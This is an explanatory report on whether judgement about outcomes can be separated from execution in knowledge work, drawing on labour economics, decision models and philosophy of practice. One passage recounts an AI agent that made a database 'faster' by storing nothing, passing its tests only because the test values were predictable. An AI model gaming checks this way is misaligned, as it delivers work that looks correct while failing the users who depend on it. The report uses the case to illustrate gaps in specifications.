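# Whether judgement about outcomes can be separated from execution in knowledge work

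## What judgement and execution mean in a knowledge job

Knowledge work is labour in which knowledge is both the raw material and the product, a definition that *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) takes from the management writers Peter Drucker and Thomas Davenport. Analysts, lawyers, engineers and managers do this kind of work. Discussions of AI at work often divide such a job into judgement, in which a person decides which results matter, and execution, in which a machine does the work needed to produce them. Researchers disagree about whether knowledge jobs can be divided this way.

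### A customer count

Suppose a subscription company has 10,000 customers. Before a board meeting, a manager asks an analyst how many of them left last quarter. The analyst finds that 400 cancelled and another 300 paused their subscriptions, so 4% of customers left if only cancellations count, or 7% if pauses count too. The board's rule is that if more than 5% leave, it pays for a campaign of discounts and phone calls to win people back.

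Nobody in this story thinks of the count as a decision. The step looks mechanical, since the query takes a few minutes and the analyst may well pick a definition by copying last quarter's query or ticking whichever filter is on the screen. But under the directors' own rule, that choice determines whether the company spends the money, before they discuss the figure and vote.

Writers on AI and work use "execution" and "judgement" loosely, so this report defines them. *Execution* is producing the output while taking the aim as given, such as writing the query, running it and putting the number on a slide. *Judgement*, used here more narrowly than good sense in general, is deciding which outcomes matter and how much, including what counts as done. It includes deciding whether a paused customer is a loss worth worrying about and setting the 5% threshold.

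The threshold depends on *payoffs*, the value to the decision-maker of taking a given action in a given situation. Suppose the company loses $100,000 if it runs the campaign when customers are not really leaving, $400,000 if it does nothing when they are, and nothing in the other two cases. If p is the chance that customers really are leaving, the campaign is worth running when 400,000 × p is greater than 100,000 × (1 − p), or when p is above 20%. If the directors worry that discounts teach customers to threaten to leave, and so put the cost of a needless campaign at $400,000 as well, the threshold rises to 50% even though the data are the same.

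*Prediction* is estimating an unknown fact or future event from available information, without saying how much it matters. The obvious prediction here is whether the paused customers will come back. If each has an 80% chance of returning, the company can expect to lose 400 + 60 = 460 customers for good, or 4.6%, and the board does nothing. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss is 520, or 5.2%, and the campaign goes ahead. The decision changes at a two-thirds chance of return.

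A good enough forecast would settle the quarrel over definitions only if the directors' concern is permanent loss. A company short of cash this quarter cares that 700 customers have stopped paying, so the right figure for that company is 7% even if every paused customer returns in the spring. Someone has to decide whether permanent loss or current cash matters more before anyone knows what to forecast. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds an economic model of AI on this difference between estimating the situation and working out the payoffs.

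A *specification* is a statement of what someone wants, complete enough for someone else to act on. "How many customers left last quarter?" is not complete enough, but "Count the accounts that moved to cancelled between 1 July and 30 September, and leave out paused accounts" comes much closer. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, calls the difference between written requirements and what people actually intend the requirement gap. It attributes the gap to omission, ambiguity, conflict between requirements, and change in what people want. The customer question is ambiguous, as is the paper's example of an instruction to prioritise VIP traffic, which a networking team and a billing team may understand differently.

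*Evaluation* is deciding whether a finished output is correct and fit for use. When the output is someone else's, or a machine's, this checking is called *verification*. A colleague who reruns the analyst's query and also gets 400 has confirmed the arithmetic, but rerunning the query can't show whether 400 is the right number to give the board. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out delegated work, describes evaluation as checking that work against explicit acceptance criteria. On that description, somebody already exercised judgement when they wrote the criteria.

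Krentsel and colleagues describe a case in which the evaluation criteria were inadequate. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database that keeps whatever values its users give it. The agent increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test. But the test values were predictable, so it regenerated them on demand and stored nothing. Nobody had specified that the store must keep its users' data. The evaluation ran as designed, yet the result was useless as a database. So evaluation draws on judgement, but a competent evaluation can still miss what people care about.

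### Three activities that share a name

In ordinary speech, "judgement" covers setting aims, forecasting consequences and checking quality. A manager who praises an analyst's judgement might mean that the analyst knows what the board cares about, correctly guessed that the paused customers would return, or noticed that the query counted some accounts twice. One person may be good at all three, which is probably why people have used a single word for them for so long. But the word is too broad for deciding which of them to give to a machine.

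Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) blurs judgement with specification and evaluation. Its central claim is that as AI agents take on more of the execution, people gain room to "direct the work, make the calls, and own the outcomes". THISDAY's *How Frontier Firms Are Re-building Operating Model for AI* (2026) quotes a passage from the same research on the growing need for people to "set direction, define standards and evaluate outcomes". Setting direction is judgement in the narrow sense, defining standards is closer to specification, and evaluating outcomes is separate from both. A machine could be good at one of these and poor at another.

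The survey behind the report covered 20,000 knowledge workers who use AI, in ten countries. Asked which human skills matter more as AI takes on more work, 50% chose quality control of AI output and 46% chose critical thinking, meaning objective analysis and reasoned judgement. The first is about checking and the second is mostly about analysis, so neither is directly about choosing aims. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, also lists setting clear intent among the things "only humans can do", but a survey of workers cannot test that claim. The figures are decent evidence that people who use AI see themselves as its checkers, but weak evidence that deciding what matters will stay with people.

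Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also criticise the word "judgement" in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of research on human and AI performance. They separate preference-setting (specifying goals and payoffs) from verification competence (skill in evaluating output). They expect verification competence to fade without practice, but see no obvious reason why preference-setting should. If they are right, a company's staff could remain clear about its goals while gradually losing the ability to tell whether the output meets them.

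### Jobs as lists of tasks

Economists who study automation usually describe a job as a list of tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability to perform tasks. The analyst's tasks might be to extract records, compute statistics, prepare charts and brief managers. Economists call the set of tasks in a job a *task bundle*.

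This way of looking at work owes much to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Economists had usually measured how demanding an occupation was by its workers' schooling, but Autor and colleagues examined the tasks those workers did, using the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and employment data from 1960 to 1998. Researchers now mostly use O\*NET, the US database that replaced the dictionary. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* groups O\*NET's task descriptions into 18 activities that recur across occupations. Microsoft used O\*NET categories to sort about 105,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant, and classed 49% of them as support for cognitive work such as analysis and problem-solving. AI *exposure* scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or speed up, start from similar task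 lists.

A list of tasks records activities but leaves out the decisions people make while doing them. For example, "Compute the share of customers who left" doesn't mention the choice of how to treat paused accounts. Autor (2026) raises a related doubt about whether tasks are enough in his lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. When jobs bundle tasks together, the same task can play a different role in different occupations. A trainee who computes the figure for an internal dashboard and a finance director who computes it for the board are doing the same task on paper, but the choice of definition has very different consequences in each case.

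### Routine and non-routine work

The best-known division of tasks in this literature is between routine and non-routine. Autor and colleagues call a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their main example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A task is *non-routine* if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them down. They draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". What a skilled person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words is usually called *tacit knowledge*. Among office tasks, Autor and colleagues listed calculation and record-keeping as routine, and medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others as non-routine.

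They then put the distinction into a simple production function:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers are added, so a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. Non-routine labour multiplies the total, so each hour of it produces more as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them. The model therefore predicts that human effort will shift out of routine tasks, and the data broadly fit this prediction. Autor and colleagues ranked the task content of work on a percentile scale with the 1960 average at 50. By 1998 non-routine analytic work had risen to 58.7 and non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, to 62.2, while routine cognitive work had fallen to 44.4.

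Whether a task is routine is a separate question from whether it is judgement or execution. One of the paper's examples of a non-routine task is driving a car through city traffic. A taxi passenger exercises judgement in choosing the destination, and the driver executes that choice, even though driving was far beyond what a programmer could write rules for in 2003. Drafting a contract for a client with settled aims is also mostly execution, although it takes a lawyer years to learn.

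Routine work can also involve judgement. The customer count is classed as routine because it is calculation and record-keeping, but it contains the one choice that decided the outcome. If the company then adopts a written rule that a pause of more than 30 days counts as leaving, whoever picked 30 days has made the judgement, and every later analyst who applies the rule is doing routine execution.

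The line between routine and non-routine work also shifts with technology. Autor and colleagues defined routine work as what programmers could specify in rules, and noted that pattern-recognition software, then under development, had so far played little part in the spread of computers. Current AI systems learn from examples and do much that nobody can write rules for. Autor's 2026 slides introduce the difference between AI and traditional computing through Polanyi's contrast between explicit and tacit knowledge. AI has therefore crossed the line into non-routine work, but that alone doesn't show whether it can decide what matters.

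### Why the question matters now

In traditional programming, a programmer had to spell out every instruction, including whether to count paused accounts as lost customers, and so had at least a chance of noticing the choice. An AI agent asked "how many customers left?" can pick a definition itself and return a number without mentioning the definition.

Agents now work for long stretches between human instructions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by the AI evaluation organisation METR. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of a task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's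 original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and the November 2026 update shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. Longer tasks involve more choices like the one about paused customers, which the agent makes before anyone looks at the result.

The models did worse on tasks in the same METR update that had no neat answers. Newsroom America reports that the models were asked to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article groups both results under "judgment", but the tasks test different abilities. Designing a useful evaluation requires, among much else, a sense of what is worth measuring, while scoring an argument means assessing a finished product. A model might improve at either without improving at the other.

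Krentsel and colleagues expect that as software becomes cheap to write, the scarce inputs will be human judgement about requirements and realistic testing. Margondai and colleagues likewise want the human role to move towards specification, verification and oversight, though they concede that the shift appears in experiments but barely in labour-market data. Both groups assume that people can keep one part of the work while handing over the rest. There are four main positions on whether they can.

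One view is that judgement and execution can be separated, with the directors saying what each outcome is worth to them and a machine doing the forecasting and counting. Others hold that aims take shape only during the work, so the directors find out what they mean by a customer having "left" when somebody shows them 300 paused accounts. Others think separation is possible, but that someone then has to write the specification, check the result and accept the consequences of anything the specification missed. Some expect machines to learn the judgement too, for instance by studying which customers boards have worried about in the past.

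## The case that judgement can be separated from prediction and action

The directors in the customer example knew their payoffs in dollars before the forecast arrived. Most theories of decision-making also assume that the payoffs are already known. Agrawal and colleagues start with how decision-makers come to know them. Their model is probably the most exact statement of the view that judgement is a separate part of a decision, which a person can supply while a machine supplies the forecast.

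### A choice with unknown payoffs

In the standard problem, a decision-maker picks an action x. The result depends on θ, the state of the world, which the decision-maker doesn't know. A forecast provides a signal s, and F(θ|s) gives the probability of each state in light of that signal. The payoff from taking action x in state θ is u(x, θ). The decision-maker picks the x with the highest expected payoff:

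max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s)

For the board, x is whether to run the campaign, θ is whether customers are really leaving, and s is the analyst's figure. A better forecast improves F but does not change u.

Agrawal and colleagues drop the assumption that the decision-maker knows u. Finding out what an action is worth in a given state takes time and effort, and they call that effort judgement. This is close to judgement in the narrow sense, except that they treat payoffs as something a person discovers, so the payoffs exist before anyone thinks about them. They also assume that only people can exercise judgement. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, object more broadly to economic models of AI that treat human judgement as "exogenous", meaning given from outside the model.

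They illustrate the idea with credit-card fraud. A bank has to approve or refuse a payment. If it knew for certain whether the payment was fraudulent, the choice would be obvious. Since it doesn't, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Suppose the payment is for $500, the bank bears any loss from fraud, and its software puts the chance of fraud at 2%. Approving the payment then costs the bank $10 on average. Refusing it offends an honest customer 98% of the time, so the bank should refuse only if offending an honest customer costs it less than about $10.20. Somebody at the bank has to work out that cost, because it can't be derived from the chance of fraud.

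If the software in this example predicted perfectly, the bank would no longer need to know what an offended customer costs, so better prediction would remove the need for judgement. In the formal model, however, the decision-maker, unlike the bank, doesn't know which action is better in a given state, and would still have to work that out even with a perfect forecast.

A second example, from radiology, involves more payoffs. Software might give a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whoever decides on a biopsy needs to know the value of doing one, and of not doing one, in each of the three cases. Once software makes the prediction, the person who used to read the scan need not be the one who judges those values. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that should be the radiologist, someone later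 in the process, or someone in a new job combining radiology with pathology.

### An example with two states

Suppose there are two equally likely states, A and B. The safe action yields 5 in either state. The risky action yields 9 in one state and 0 in the other, but the decision-maker doesn't know in which state it yields 9.

With neither a forecast nor judgement, the risky action is worth (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 on average, so the decision-maker takes the safe action, which yields 5. If they have only a perfect forecast and it shows that the state is A, they still don't know whether the risky action yields 9 or 0 in A, so it is still worth 4.5 and they take the safe action. With only judgement, they know that the risky action yields 9 in A and 0 in B, but the two states are equally likely, so they take the safe action again. With both, they take the risky action in A and the safe action in B,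 and average (9 + 5)/2 = 7.

The forecast is therefore worth 0 without judgement and 2 with it. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one raises the value of the other. A hopeful view of AI and jobs depends on this result. It holds that human judgement should become more valuable as machines make forecasts easier to produce.

The example assumes that exactly one state is good. In the authors' full set-up, each state has an independent chance v of being good. With v = ½, both states are good a quarter of the time, and a person who learns that both are good can take the risky action without a forecast. Judgement alone therefore has value, as the right-hand column shows.

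| What the decision-maker has | Exactly one good state | Each state good with chance ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction only | 5 | 5 |
| Judgement only, at no cost | 5 | 6 |
| Both, at no cost | 7 | 7 |

The 6 is a quarter of 9 plus three quarters of 5. Prediction is still worth more to someone with judgement than to someone without, but the gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.

### When easier judgement makes a forecast less valuable

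Judgement also takes time in the model. In each period a person who thinks about one state has a chance λ of working out its payoff, and a discount factor δ makes later payoffs worth less. Agrawal and colleagues combine the two into one measure of the quality of judgement:

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

Someone who has a 50% chance of working out the payoff each period, and who values next period's payoff at 90% of today's, scores 0.91, compared with 1 for someone who always works it out within one period.

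With payoffs of 9, 5 and 0 and v = ½, the paper's formulas give the value of a perfect forecast for people with different scores. People who score below 0.71 take so long to judge that they do better to take the safe 5 at once, so the forecast is worth nothing to them. Above 0.71, its value rises to about 1.08 at a score of 0.96, then falls to 1.00 at a score of 1.

The reversal comes from how much thinking people do when they have no forecast. Slow judges examine at most one state, while quick judges who find the first state good go on to examine the second. Getting quicker therefore helps quick judges think about both states when they have no forecast, but only about the coming state when they have one. Once people are quick enough to go on to a second state, prediction and judgement are substitutes, because better judgement reduces the value of a forecast.

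In the abstract of the working-paper version, Agrawal and colleagues say that prediction and judgement are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". This condition excludes cases where judgement is too difficult, but not those where it is so easy that the two become substitutes. The effect is slight in this example, about 0.08 on a decision worth 6 or 7. Still, the model does not support the popular claim that cheap prediction always makes judgement more valuable.

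### Many states and automated decisions

Most real decisions involve more than two possible states. Suppose there are ten, all equally likely, and the software can recognise four of them. When one of the other six occurs, the software can't tell which, and the decision-maker takes the safe action. With the same payoffs, raising the quality of judgement from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.28 to the average payoff. If the software learns to recognise eight states, the same improvement adds 0.56, because judgement is useful more often. But if there are twenty states and the software still recognises only four, the improvement adds 0.14.

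It also adds just 0.14 if the software recognises eight of the ten states but somebody has already programmed the right action for six of them. Agrawal and colleagues therefore say that the effect of better prediction on judgement depends on whether better prediction leads to automated decisions. Their example is the self-driving car. Engineers can describe fairly easily what a car should do in different situations, so once software can recognise the situation, nobody has to decide anything on the road. People still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier, when they write the program.

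The authors speculate that machines will take over the most common states, where people already know the best action, and the rarest, where nobody knows anything better than a default that a machine can apply. People would keep the states in between, which software can recognise but which arise too rarely for anyone to have written down the best action. If so, very complex work may be easier to automate than it looks.

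Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that full automation requires someone to be able to specify the desired action for every possible prediction. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. One of their office examples is Gmail's Smart Reply, which scans an incoming email and suggests three answers. An executive assistant typically drafts replies for someone else to approve, so the software can take over that whole task. A loan clerk who answers routine enquiries also gets the suggestions, but still decides what to send. Whether the software replaces labour or assists it therefore depends on who made the decision before.

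Automation also changes when people have to exercise judgement. A person can wait for a forecast and then think only about the state it predicts, which the 2019 chapter lists as a benefit of prediction. Whoever automates the decision has to think beforehand about every state the machine will handle, including many that may never occur. Agrawal and colleagues compare this with writing a contract. They cite the economist Jean Tirole, who observed that a buyer and a seller could easily foresee a rise in the price of oil, yet may not think to write it into their agreement. Whoever wrote the board's 5% rule could likewise have foreseen paused accounts. The model therefore supports two different divisions of labour, one in which a person judges each case after the machine has forecast it and another in which a person tries to finish judging before the machine starts.

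### What a university wants from its students

In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, published alongside the chapter, Prat (2019) writes that almost all economists, computer scientists and decision scientists assume the decision-maker knows the payoffs. Prat, an economist who studies organisations, calls that assumption "highly unrealistic" and finds the fraud example convincing, since a bank can't easily say what refusing an honest customer costs it in the long run.

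Prat adds the example of a university admissions office, which can train software on past students' records to predict an applicant's grades. But the university also wants alumni who will improve its academic reputation and keep it financially sound, and it doesn't know how grades relate to that. In Prat's view, analysing big data cannot solve this sort of judgement problem.

That seems only partly right, because the example mixes a question of fact with a question of value. The factual question is whether students with high grades become successful alumni, which a university with decades of records could roughly forecast. The value question is how much the university should care about successful alumni compared with ethical ones. The bank's problem divides in the same way. The cost of offending an honest customer depends largely on how many such customers close their accounts, which banks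 routinely predict.

The formula puts both kinds of ignorance in u. But the bank could redefine the state θ to include how the customer will react. Part of what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement would then become prediction, leaving only the question of how much the bank minds losing the customer. Judgement can therefore be separated from prediction in theory, but the boundary depends on how finely the state is described. As forecasting improves, machines will probably take over more of what people now call judgement, leaving people with judgement in the narrow sense, which may be a small part of the working day.

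The gap between a forecast and an aim also makes it hard to manage the people who do the judging. A university can tell its admissions office to admit students who will get high grades, which makes the office easy to assess but may not serve the university's aim. Or it can ask the office to further the university's long-term reputation, which is closer to that aim but hard to measure. Prat suggests that as AI gets cheaper, organisations should lean towards rewarding judgement.

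Prat also points out that people respond to forecasting software. Fraudsters change their tactics once a bank installs a new detection system, and a consulting industry advises university applicants on how to meet admissions criteria. Choosing a forecasting method therefore changes what there is to forecast, and no data exist yet on how people will react. A bank can't leave prediction entirely to its software in this case, because judging what the software is worth means thinking about what fraudsters will do next.

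### Adding execution to the model

The model in the 2019 chapter treats choosing an action and carrying it out as the same thing. Carrying it out takes no resources, and nobody does it badly. The model separates judgement from prediction, but it therefore shows little about whether judgement can be separated from execution, which is the separation most people have in mind when they talk about handing work to AI.

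Execution does appear in a later model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. A worker improves a piece of work in rounds, as a designer does with a product. In each round the worker has some chance γ of spotting something to improve, which the authors call opportunity judgement. Carrying out the improvement takes effort and implementation skill. The worker also needs payoff judgement, the ability to know which action to take in a given state, which is what the 2019 chapter called simply judgement. When the worker fails to spot anything further, the process ends. If each improvement brings a net benefit M, the simplest version of the model gives the whole process a value of

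V = γM / (1 − γ)

A worker with γ = 0.5 gets a total of M and one with γ = 0.8 gets 4M, so a tool that raises M by 1 is worth 1 to the first worker and 4 to the second. In the model, opportunity judgement always complements such a tool, while implementation skill is a substitute. Payoff judgement can be either a complement or a substitute, because people put in less effort when they have a better tool, and if they reduce it enough, their success rate falls.

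Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that few studies measure these abilities separately. The closest they found is an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave ChatGPT to randomly chosen participants in a university debate competition. It helped weaker debaters make clearer arguments, and helped stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and refutation. This could mean that ChatGPT replaced skill in execution and amplified judgement, although refuting an opponent also takes skill in execution. The experiment is also weak evidence about judging which outcomes matter, because everyone in a debate already knows that the aim is to win.

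The model also treats judgement and execution as separate abilities, although the designer alternates between them, spotting each improvement after seeing the last one. To automate the process, someone has to fix both kinds of judgement in advance, and each is assumed to lose some quality as a result. These losses compound, so a machine that is 10% worse than a worker with γ = 0.8 at both kinds of judgement, but just as good at implementation, produces about 58% of the value the worker would, leaving costs aside.

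The paper concludes that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because they make flexible human judgement more productive. This assumes that the tools improve while the automated system's judgement does not. That assumption was reasonable for design software, but with AI agents the tool and the automated system are often the same product, so the next version may well improve both.

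### Judgement that comes from acting

In the 2019 chapter, a person exercises judgement by thinking through what an action would be worth, then forgets the answer once the decision is over. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, a companion paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), instead models judgement as learned from experience. In each period, the AI identifies the current state for the decision-maker. With some probability, the decision-maker then learns the risky action's payoff in that state and remembers it from then on. They can't learn the payoff in a state without knowing they are in it, so they learn nothing without the AI's forecast.

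The paper also says that a decision-maker who takes the default action learns nothing about the alternative. This doesn't fit well with the main version of the model, in which the decision-maker learns before acting. It fits much better with a variant near the end of the paper, in which the decision-maker learns by taking the risky action in a known state and seeing what happens.

With the earlier payoffs and v = ½, the risky action is worth 4.5 on average when its payoff is unknown, so trying it means giving up only 0.5. Afterwards the decision-maker gets an average of 7 instead of 5 whenever that state returns, which is half the time, so the knowledge is worth 1 a period. At a discount factor of 0.9, those future gains are worth 9 today. If a bad result means losing 20 rather than getting 0, the risky action is worth −5.5 on average, and trying it means giving up 10.5, more than the 9 to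 be gained. The decision-maker then sticks with the safe action for ever and never learns the risky action's payoff, however good the forecasts are.

The board could be in this position, because its directors were unsure what a needless campaign would cost. Running a campaign and watching what customers do the next year would probably teach them more than months of argument. If they never run one, they will keep guessing at their threshold.

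If people learn payoffs by acting, the case for separation is weaker, because they can't write down everything they want before the work begins and then leave a machine to carry it out. The separation is also least complete for new decisions, where Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most in learning payoffs.

Even with this concession, the basic distinction still holds. Learning that the state is A is different from learning the payoff of the risky action in A, and each is of little use without the other. In the model, the person who learns the payoffs also doesn't have to do the work. An agency or an AI agent could run the board's campaign, as long as the directors know what situation the company was in and see the result. Once the directors have learned the payoffs, they can write them down and delegate the decision.

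Experience can even make the forecast unnecessary. Half of the decision-makers in the two-state example eventually learn that one action is better in both states, and they stop paying for the AI. The other half still need it and would pay up to 2 per period. Judgement and prediction are then as separate as they are in the 2019 chapter, but the decision-makers had to act on forecasts for a while to reach that point.

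Throughout the model, the payoff is a fixed number that people have to discover, though according to a footnote in the pricing paper, machines may in time predict it by watching what people choose. The model can accommodate people who, as the economics blog Knowledge Problem puts it, "discover preferences" by observing outcomes, as long as the preferences don't change in the process. If running the campaign leads the directors to care more about loyal customers than about the number of customers, it has changed the value of u rather than revealed it, and the model doesn't describe how that happens.

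## The case that aims take shape during the work

In the models of Agrawal and colleagues, the directors' payoffs exist before anyone works them out. Earlier thinkers, from the American philosopher John Dewey to the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, argued that people do not usually start a piece of work with their aims complete. If they are right, directors who try to tell a machine everything that matters before the work starts will leave things out however careful they are, because some of their aims will form only after the work has begun.

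### Targets and harbours

Dewey (1922) argues in *Human Nature and Conduct* that ends "arise and function within action". Moral philosophers had mostly treated an end as something beyond an activity, which the activity exists to reach. Dewey calls his ends "ends-in-view", the foreseen consequences that influence a person's deliberation and eventually settle it. On his account, people threw and shot by instinct before they had targets. They noticed the results, liked some of them, and then made targets so that shooting would be more effective and interesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a newborn baby, who at first cries from hunger with no end in view, then notices that crying brings food, and later cries in order to be fed.

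An end-in-view also guides present action. A sailor thinks about the harbour because doing so helps set today's course, and reaching the harbour begins some other activity. The board's 5% threshold is an end-in-view in this sense. It helps the directors decide what to do about customers this quarter, and they have no reason to keep it once it stops helping.

Dewey separates aims from wishes. A wish becomes an aim only when somebody works it out in terms of the means available. Many people must have wished for light without the trouble of oil and lamps, he writes, and glow-worms and lightning suggested that it was possible, but it remained a dream until Edison studied how such light arises and gathered the means of reproducing it. By that standard, a director who says "I want loyal customers" and delegates the rest has supplied only a wish. Turning it into an aim requires knowing what discounts,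 better service or longer contracts would do, and the people who run the campaigns know most about that.

He also distrusts anyone who focuses on a single end. Every act has many effects, and a person who looks only at the desired one can avoid noticing the others. His examples are executives and statesmen, but the AI agent that made a database faster by storing nothing is another.

Dewey argues from illustrations like these, which show where aims come from more clearly than they show that aims keep changing. Once an aim exists, anyone can pursue it, including a machine. He does say that new activities keep producing new consequences, and so new aims, but he doesn't try to determine how often this happens in an established profession.

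### Choosing the values and the policy together

The political economist Charles Lindblom made a similar case about government in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), which contrasts two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, officials clarify their values first and then analyse which policy would serve those values. In the "branch" method, which he thought officials actually use, choosing values and analysing policies are "closely intertwined".

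Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, uses the example of someone buying a car to explain the branch method. He argues that the buyer chooses a car and a mix of values at the same time, whereas an economist might say that the buyer wants speed, convenience, status and good looks in certain proportions and picks the car that best provides them. Good looks, for example, may have played no part in the decision to go shopping and start to matter only when the buyer compares particular cars. If asked afterwards to describe these preferences, the buyer could do little except point to the car they bought and the ones they rejected.

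Officials are in the same position, he argues, and they also have to agree with one another. One politician may want a tax cut for its own sake while another wants it to reduce unemployment. They can both vote for it, but they would never agree on what it is for. Two of the subscription company's directors might likewise support the win-back campaign, one to protect cash and the other to keep loyal customers. If they had to agree on a list of payoffs first, they might never approve the campaign. When directors agree only on the campaign, the board has a decision but no single set of payoffs behind it. This is a problem for any plan that relies on "the board" to supply the judgement.

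Lindblom accepts in a footnote that if decision-makers' objectives are defined by the policy they choose, nobody can criticise the choice for failing to serve those objectives. He suggests that a rational decision is then mainly one whose results the decision-maker predicted accurately. By that test alone, an official who picked a policy at random and correctly predicted its results would have decided rationally. Most people would say that the official had left something out, most obviously judgement.

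His evidence is mostly familiar experience, and he says he would like to see research document the limits he describes. A more basic problem is that he runs together three claims. The car buyer doesn't think of good looks until the cars are there to compare, so the aim was unknown at the start. The buyer can describe the preferences only by pointing, so they are hard to put into words. Lindblom adds that in the long run policy choices influence objectives as much as the reverse, so the work changes the aim. Any of these could be true without the others, and they have different consequences for someone who wants to hand work to a machine.

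### Aims that are unknown at the start

An economic policy adviser can have an aim without knowing exactly what it is. Lindblom observes that policy analysts find it extremely difficult to say how much inflation they would tolerate for a given fall in unemployment, but they can choose between two particular policies that differ slightly in both. The adviser may well care about inflation and unemployment in some definite proportion, but has never had occasion to find out what it is.

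In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber called the problems of social planning "wicked". They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or a chess problem, where the task and what counts as success are both clear. They argued that nobody can fully state a wicked problem in advance, because what a person needs to know about the problem depends on their ideas for solving it.

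"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (Rittel and Webber, 1973) uses poverty as an example. A planner who attributes poverty to a weak regional economy will want to know about industry and investment. One who blames a lack of skills will want to know about schools, and one who suspects poor health will need different information again. Each explanation implies a different remedy and a different idea of what would count as improvement. To write a full specification before starting, the planner would have to think of every possible remedy first. The problem is also never plainly solved, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

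This argument shows that planners need an idea for a solution before they can state the problem fully, but the idea could be a sketch or a thought experiment. Rittel and Webber therefore give a good reason to draft early and to distrust long lists of requirements that nobody has tried to meet. Their argument doesn't show that the person who drafts must also decide what matters.

### Aims that nobody can write down

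People can also know what they want without being able to say it. Michael Polanyi's main example of such tacit knowledge, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), was recognizing faces. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd of thousands but can't explain how.

Polanyi considered an objection from police work. Detectives had begun showing witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could put together a fair likeness of a suspect. So perhaps people can communicate what they know about a face after all, if given the means. Polanyi replied that the witness still has to match the pictured features to remembered ones, and can't say how. Both points matter for delegation, because the police get their picture even though the witness never writes a description that would be enough to produce it.

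The best professional example comes from *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), which describes two groups working on a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B was highly motivated, and group A gave it the annotated code, a great deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Yet in several major cases group B proposed additions that made no use of facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. These patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

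Other programmers later took over group B's compiler and worked on it without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that many kinds of additions had made that structure useless.

Naur concludes that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documents are secondary. In this sense of the word, which he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a person who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is. They can also see how best to fit in something new, which depends on noticing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur holds that criteria cannot define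 this kind of resemblance, just as they cannot define the resemblance between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines.

Much of this theory is knowledge of how the code works, which belongs to execution, but some of it is judgement in the narrow sense. Naur points out that there are often many correct ways to make a required change, and that some fit the program's theory while others are patches. Group A could easily have written down its aim of keeping the compiler simple and powerful, but not what would count as doing so for changes nobody had yet proposed.

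Naur offers one other case, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and found its faults had worked with it for years, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Other teams had full documentation and guidance but regularly ran into difficulties that the installers cleared up easily. Both cases come from Naur's own experience or from people who were directly involved, and he had no comparison with a team that had better documents. They are persuasive evidence that documentation often fails, but they don't establish his conclusion that re-creating a program's theory from its documents alone is "strictly impossible". He also assumes that only people can hold such knowledge, which doesn't follow, since software now recognises faces and tunes without anybody writing down the criteria.

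### Aims that the work changes

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, distinguished problem solving from problem setting. Problem solving means finding the best means to a settled end, while problem setting means defining the decision to be made, the ends to pursue and the means to consider. Schön complained that universities trained professionals in problem solving and said little about where the problems came from.

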